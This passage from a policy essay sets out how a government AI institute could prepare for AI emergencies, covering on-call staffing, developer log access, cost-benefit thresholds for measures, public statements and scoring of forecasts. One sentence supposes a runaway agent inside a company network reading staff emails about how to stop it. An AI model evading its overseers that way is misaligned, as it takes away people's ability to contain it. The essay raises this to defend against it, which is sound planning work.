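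### What must be ready before the first call

WHO considers dedicated structures, specially trained staff and clear procedures essential in a health emergency. For an AI institute, the most basic of these is a duty rota. Staffing one post around the clock takes five or six full-time people. Having staff on call at home would be cheaper. Covering the two duty roles this way would take 12 people, each on call one week in six and free to do other work the rest of the time. AISI could probably manage this, but the smaller CAISSI might struggle.

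The assessments themselves would take surprisingly little time. Suppose the institute receives 50 reports a year. It writes a notice for each, 14 full assessments, five tested updates and two technical reports:

(50 × 1) + (14 × 8) + (5 × 24) + (2 × 60) = 402 person-days

The assessments would require the equivalent of less than two full-time staff. The numbers are guesses, but even if the true figure were three times as high, most of the institute's staff could continue their normal work. Preparation would probably take more work than the assessments.

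The institute should keep a file on each frontier model, including those that developers use only internally. The file would hold the size of the smallest complete copy, the hardware needed to run it, results from tests run with safeguards off, and the phone number of an engineer who can answer at night. The file would also be useful to a thief, so the institute would have to protect it almost as carefully as the developer protects the weights.

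Getting access to logs is harder. Ortega proposes that a government agency should have legal authority to test a model extensively after an incident, inspect some of its internal workings and read the relevant documents. Until such a law exists, an institute could ask each developer to agree in writing to:

- keep its logs for at least a year
- answer an emergency call within an hour
- let an institute engineer read the logs within 12 hours
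- leave the period under review open, so that earlier warnings aren't off limits

Developers may refuse some of this. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage. Employees can be a useful second source, and Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for them to report concerns.

Outside experts need security clearance, which can take months, so the institute should start that process before it needs them. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or hope to, and an expert from a competitor may have a reason to exaggerate the risk. The institute can still use their knowledge, but it should record their interests and let someone else set the risk level.

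At least one secure channel should not depend on the systems under attack. If an agent has entered a company's network, it may be able to read the emails in which staff discuss how to stop it. A printed list of phone numbers would be a sensible backup.

The institute also needs a rule for incidents it causes itself, such as the one AISI caused in July. Its staff should stop the activity, save the evidence and, within hours, hand the assessment to another body, such as a partner country's institute or an independent organisation like METR. The institute and that body should agree on the scope of the review in advance, which AISI and METR had not done.

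A government could have the rota, the phone numbers and a first exercise within about three months. Clearances and agreements on logs might take a year.

### When does acting pay?

An assessment helps an official only if it can change what they do. Suppose a harmful event has probability *p* if nobody acts. A measure costs *C*, and if the event would otherwise have happened, the measure averts a loss of *L*. The official pays *C* for certain and saves *p × L* on average, so acting pays when:

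p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

In the earlier example of a stolen model, the estimated chance of an attack on hospitals rose from 12% to 40% over three days. Suppose the attack would cost £100 million. Installing overdue updates would halve the chance of an attack, which is worth £50 million if one was coming. Disconnecting vulnerable systems for a month would avert £80 million but cost far more. All these figures are invented:

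| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Pays above | At 3 hours (12%) | At 24 hours (27%) | At 72 hours (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install updates | £3 million | £50 million | 6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnect systems | £30 million | £80 million | 37.5% | No | No | Only without updates |

Officials should therefore ask for the updates on the first afternoon. If the hospitals finish installing them, the chance of an attack falls to 20% and disconnecting systems is no longer worthwhile.

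Officials urgently need better evidence only if the range of the assessors' estimate includes one of the two thresholds, 6% and 37.5%. If the estimate at three hours were 7 to 25%, for example, officials should make the same two decisions wherever in that range the true figure lies.

Officials can justify a reversible measure at a lower probability than an irreversible one. Suppose a developer will know by tomorrow whether criminals are using its hosted model for an attack. If they are, each day of the attack causes £20 million of damage. Officials could take one of two measures today, either of which would stop the attack.

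One permanent measure costs £20 million. If the alarm is real, acting today prevents a day of damage worth £20 million, and officials would have had to pay for the measure tomorrow anyway. If the alarm is false, they waste £20 million. Acting today is therefore worthwhile only if the alarm is more likely to be real than false.

The other measure is to suspend the model, which costs £2 million a day. If the alarm is false, officials can restore the service the next day, limiting the loss to £2 million. A day's suspension is worth the cost if the chance of a real attack is above 10% (£2 million ÷ £20 million).

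The rule treats £1 million of losses to a hospital the same as £1 million of losses to an advertising company, and a minister might reasonably weigh them differently. It is also unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. With a loss of £1 trillion, the rule would justify spending £3 million to prevent an event with a probability of 0.0003%, which no assessor can distinguish from zero. Ministers should set a minimum probability for disruptive measures and ask for specific evidence before they act on a frightening scenario.

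### Who decides, and what the public hears

If a minister had to approve every step, the government would lose the time that a fast assessment saves. A senior official on duty could have advance authority to take cheap, private and reversible steps, such as asking hospitals to install updates. Ministers would decide on measures that interrupt a service, blame a foreign government or affect many people unconnected to the incident. In Britain, a minister could ask a developer to suspend its model but could not order it to. Whoever decides should keep a short record of the options, the reasons and the time, separate from the assessment.

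Emergency powers also need a clear trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post from 23 November, criticises proposals in California and Congress that would allow emergency shutdowns without defining what evidence would justify one. None of the proposals had become law. A government could define the trigger in the same terms as the assessment, for example a high risk level, at least moderate confidence and a developer that hasn't stopped the source.

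Officials in the European exercises found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. Hospitals should therefore hear first, and get technical details that the public doesn't need. A public statement makes sense if people need to do something, or if the news is likely to leak. It might read:

> Someone may have copied an advanced AI model from the company that made it. Hospitals are open, and patients should attend appointments as usual. We have asked hospitals to install security updates early. We don't yet know whether the copy is complete or who has it. We will give another update at 18:00 tomorrow.

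This wording gives an attacker little useful information because it doesn't name the software that needs fixing. It also avoids the phrase "no evidence of harm", which many people would take to mean there was no harm. If the institute later corrects the risk level, it should send the correction to everyone who received the original and put it at the top of the next statement.

### How to score past assessments

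An institute will have few serious incidents to learn from, so each assessment should include several predictions that someone can check within days. For a stolen model, assessors might estimate the chances that the copy is complete, that the developer finds a second affected system, and that the copy appears online within a week. The first two are more useful because a warning to hospitals can't change their outcomes.

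The Brier score, where lower is better, works well for such predictions. In the stolen-model example, the copy turned out to be complete, so the forecast of 40% at three hours scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and the forecast of 90% at 24 hours scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The institute can compare average scores at each deadline to see how much accuracy it gains by waiting. If the 72-hour forecasts were no better than the 24-hour ones, the extra tests might not be worth the effort.

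Small samples can mislead here too. Well-calibrated assessors who make 20 predictions at 80% will usually get between 12 and 19 right, so assessors who get 13 right might be overconfident or just unlucky. Past incidents can supply more data. Assessors who don't know the details of a case could receive only the facts available on a given day, make their predictions and then see the answers, which would also be good training.

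The institute should also measure how long it takes to correct a rating. Suppose evidence that contradicts a rating arrives at 10:00, staff notice the error at 13:00 and the last hospital is told at 17:00. The correction took seven hours. A better checking routine would shorten the three hours before staff noticed the error, and a better contact list would shorten the four hours spent telling people.

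Over many incidents, assessors who use their evidence fully should revise their probabilities up about as much as down. If the probabilities nearly always rise, as the European ratings did in early 2020, the assessors are probably starting too low or updating too slowly.

### Objections to the proposal

Fast assessments will cause false alarms, but the time lost is small compared with the benefit of catching most of the serious incidents. Suppose five of the institute's 50 annual reports are serious, and the duty staff pass on 90% of the serious ones and 20% of the others for a full assessment. Of the roughly 14 that go forward, nine will be false alarms. Each takes eight people for a day, so the institute loses 72 person-days a year.

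Acting on a false alarm does extra harm because hospitals may ignore the next warning. Officials can include this harm in the decision rule: if they value the lost trust at an extra £2 million per false alarm, the threshold for asking hospitals to install updates rises from 6% to almost 10%. The larger danger is that ministers will treat a low-confidence notice as a settled finding, a risk that exercises might reduce but won't remove.

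A more difficult objection is that developers control most of the evidence, so a government assessment may just give official backing to a company's own account. Victims, cloud companies and sites such as GitHub hold some of the records, and the institute can run its own tests. But these sources often can't show when the developer first had a warning or how many copies of a model are running. As a safeguard, a rule could prevent the institute from reporting more than low confidence in its likelihood estimate until its staff have seen the developer's logs. A company that wants a more reassuring assessment would then have a reason to share them.

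Developers may become more cooperative. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger incident response and for public institutions that can support independent assessments. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, the White House's AI task force has advised agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. Limiting liability could bring in more reports, but it wouldn't give assessors the right to check them.

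A duty team is cheap enough that governments can fund it alongside prevention, even if prevention might be the better use of the money. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries also raised resilience to a main research priority because prevention had shown gaps.

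Cyber security agencies already assess attacks, warn victims and work at night. The cyber agency should lead when attackers use AI in an otherwise ordinary hacking campaign, and the institute might contribute only a paragraph on what the model can do. The agency would need more help with a stolen model or a runaway agent. Its staff may know which hospitals have a security flaw, but not whether the model can exploit it or whether the model's safeguards would still work after the theft.

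The objection is strongest in the United States, where several bodies already overlap. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council warned that the June order's separate track for cyber testing could leave companies unsure which agency to work with. CISA has been missing from public discussions of the White House task force, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' concern that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. A new emergency number would add to the confusion. Developers should call the cyber agency's existing 24-hour desk, which should bring in the AI institute's duty team within minutes.
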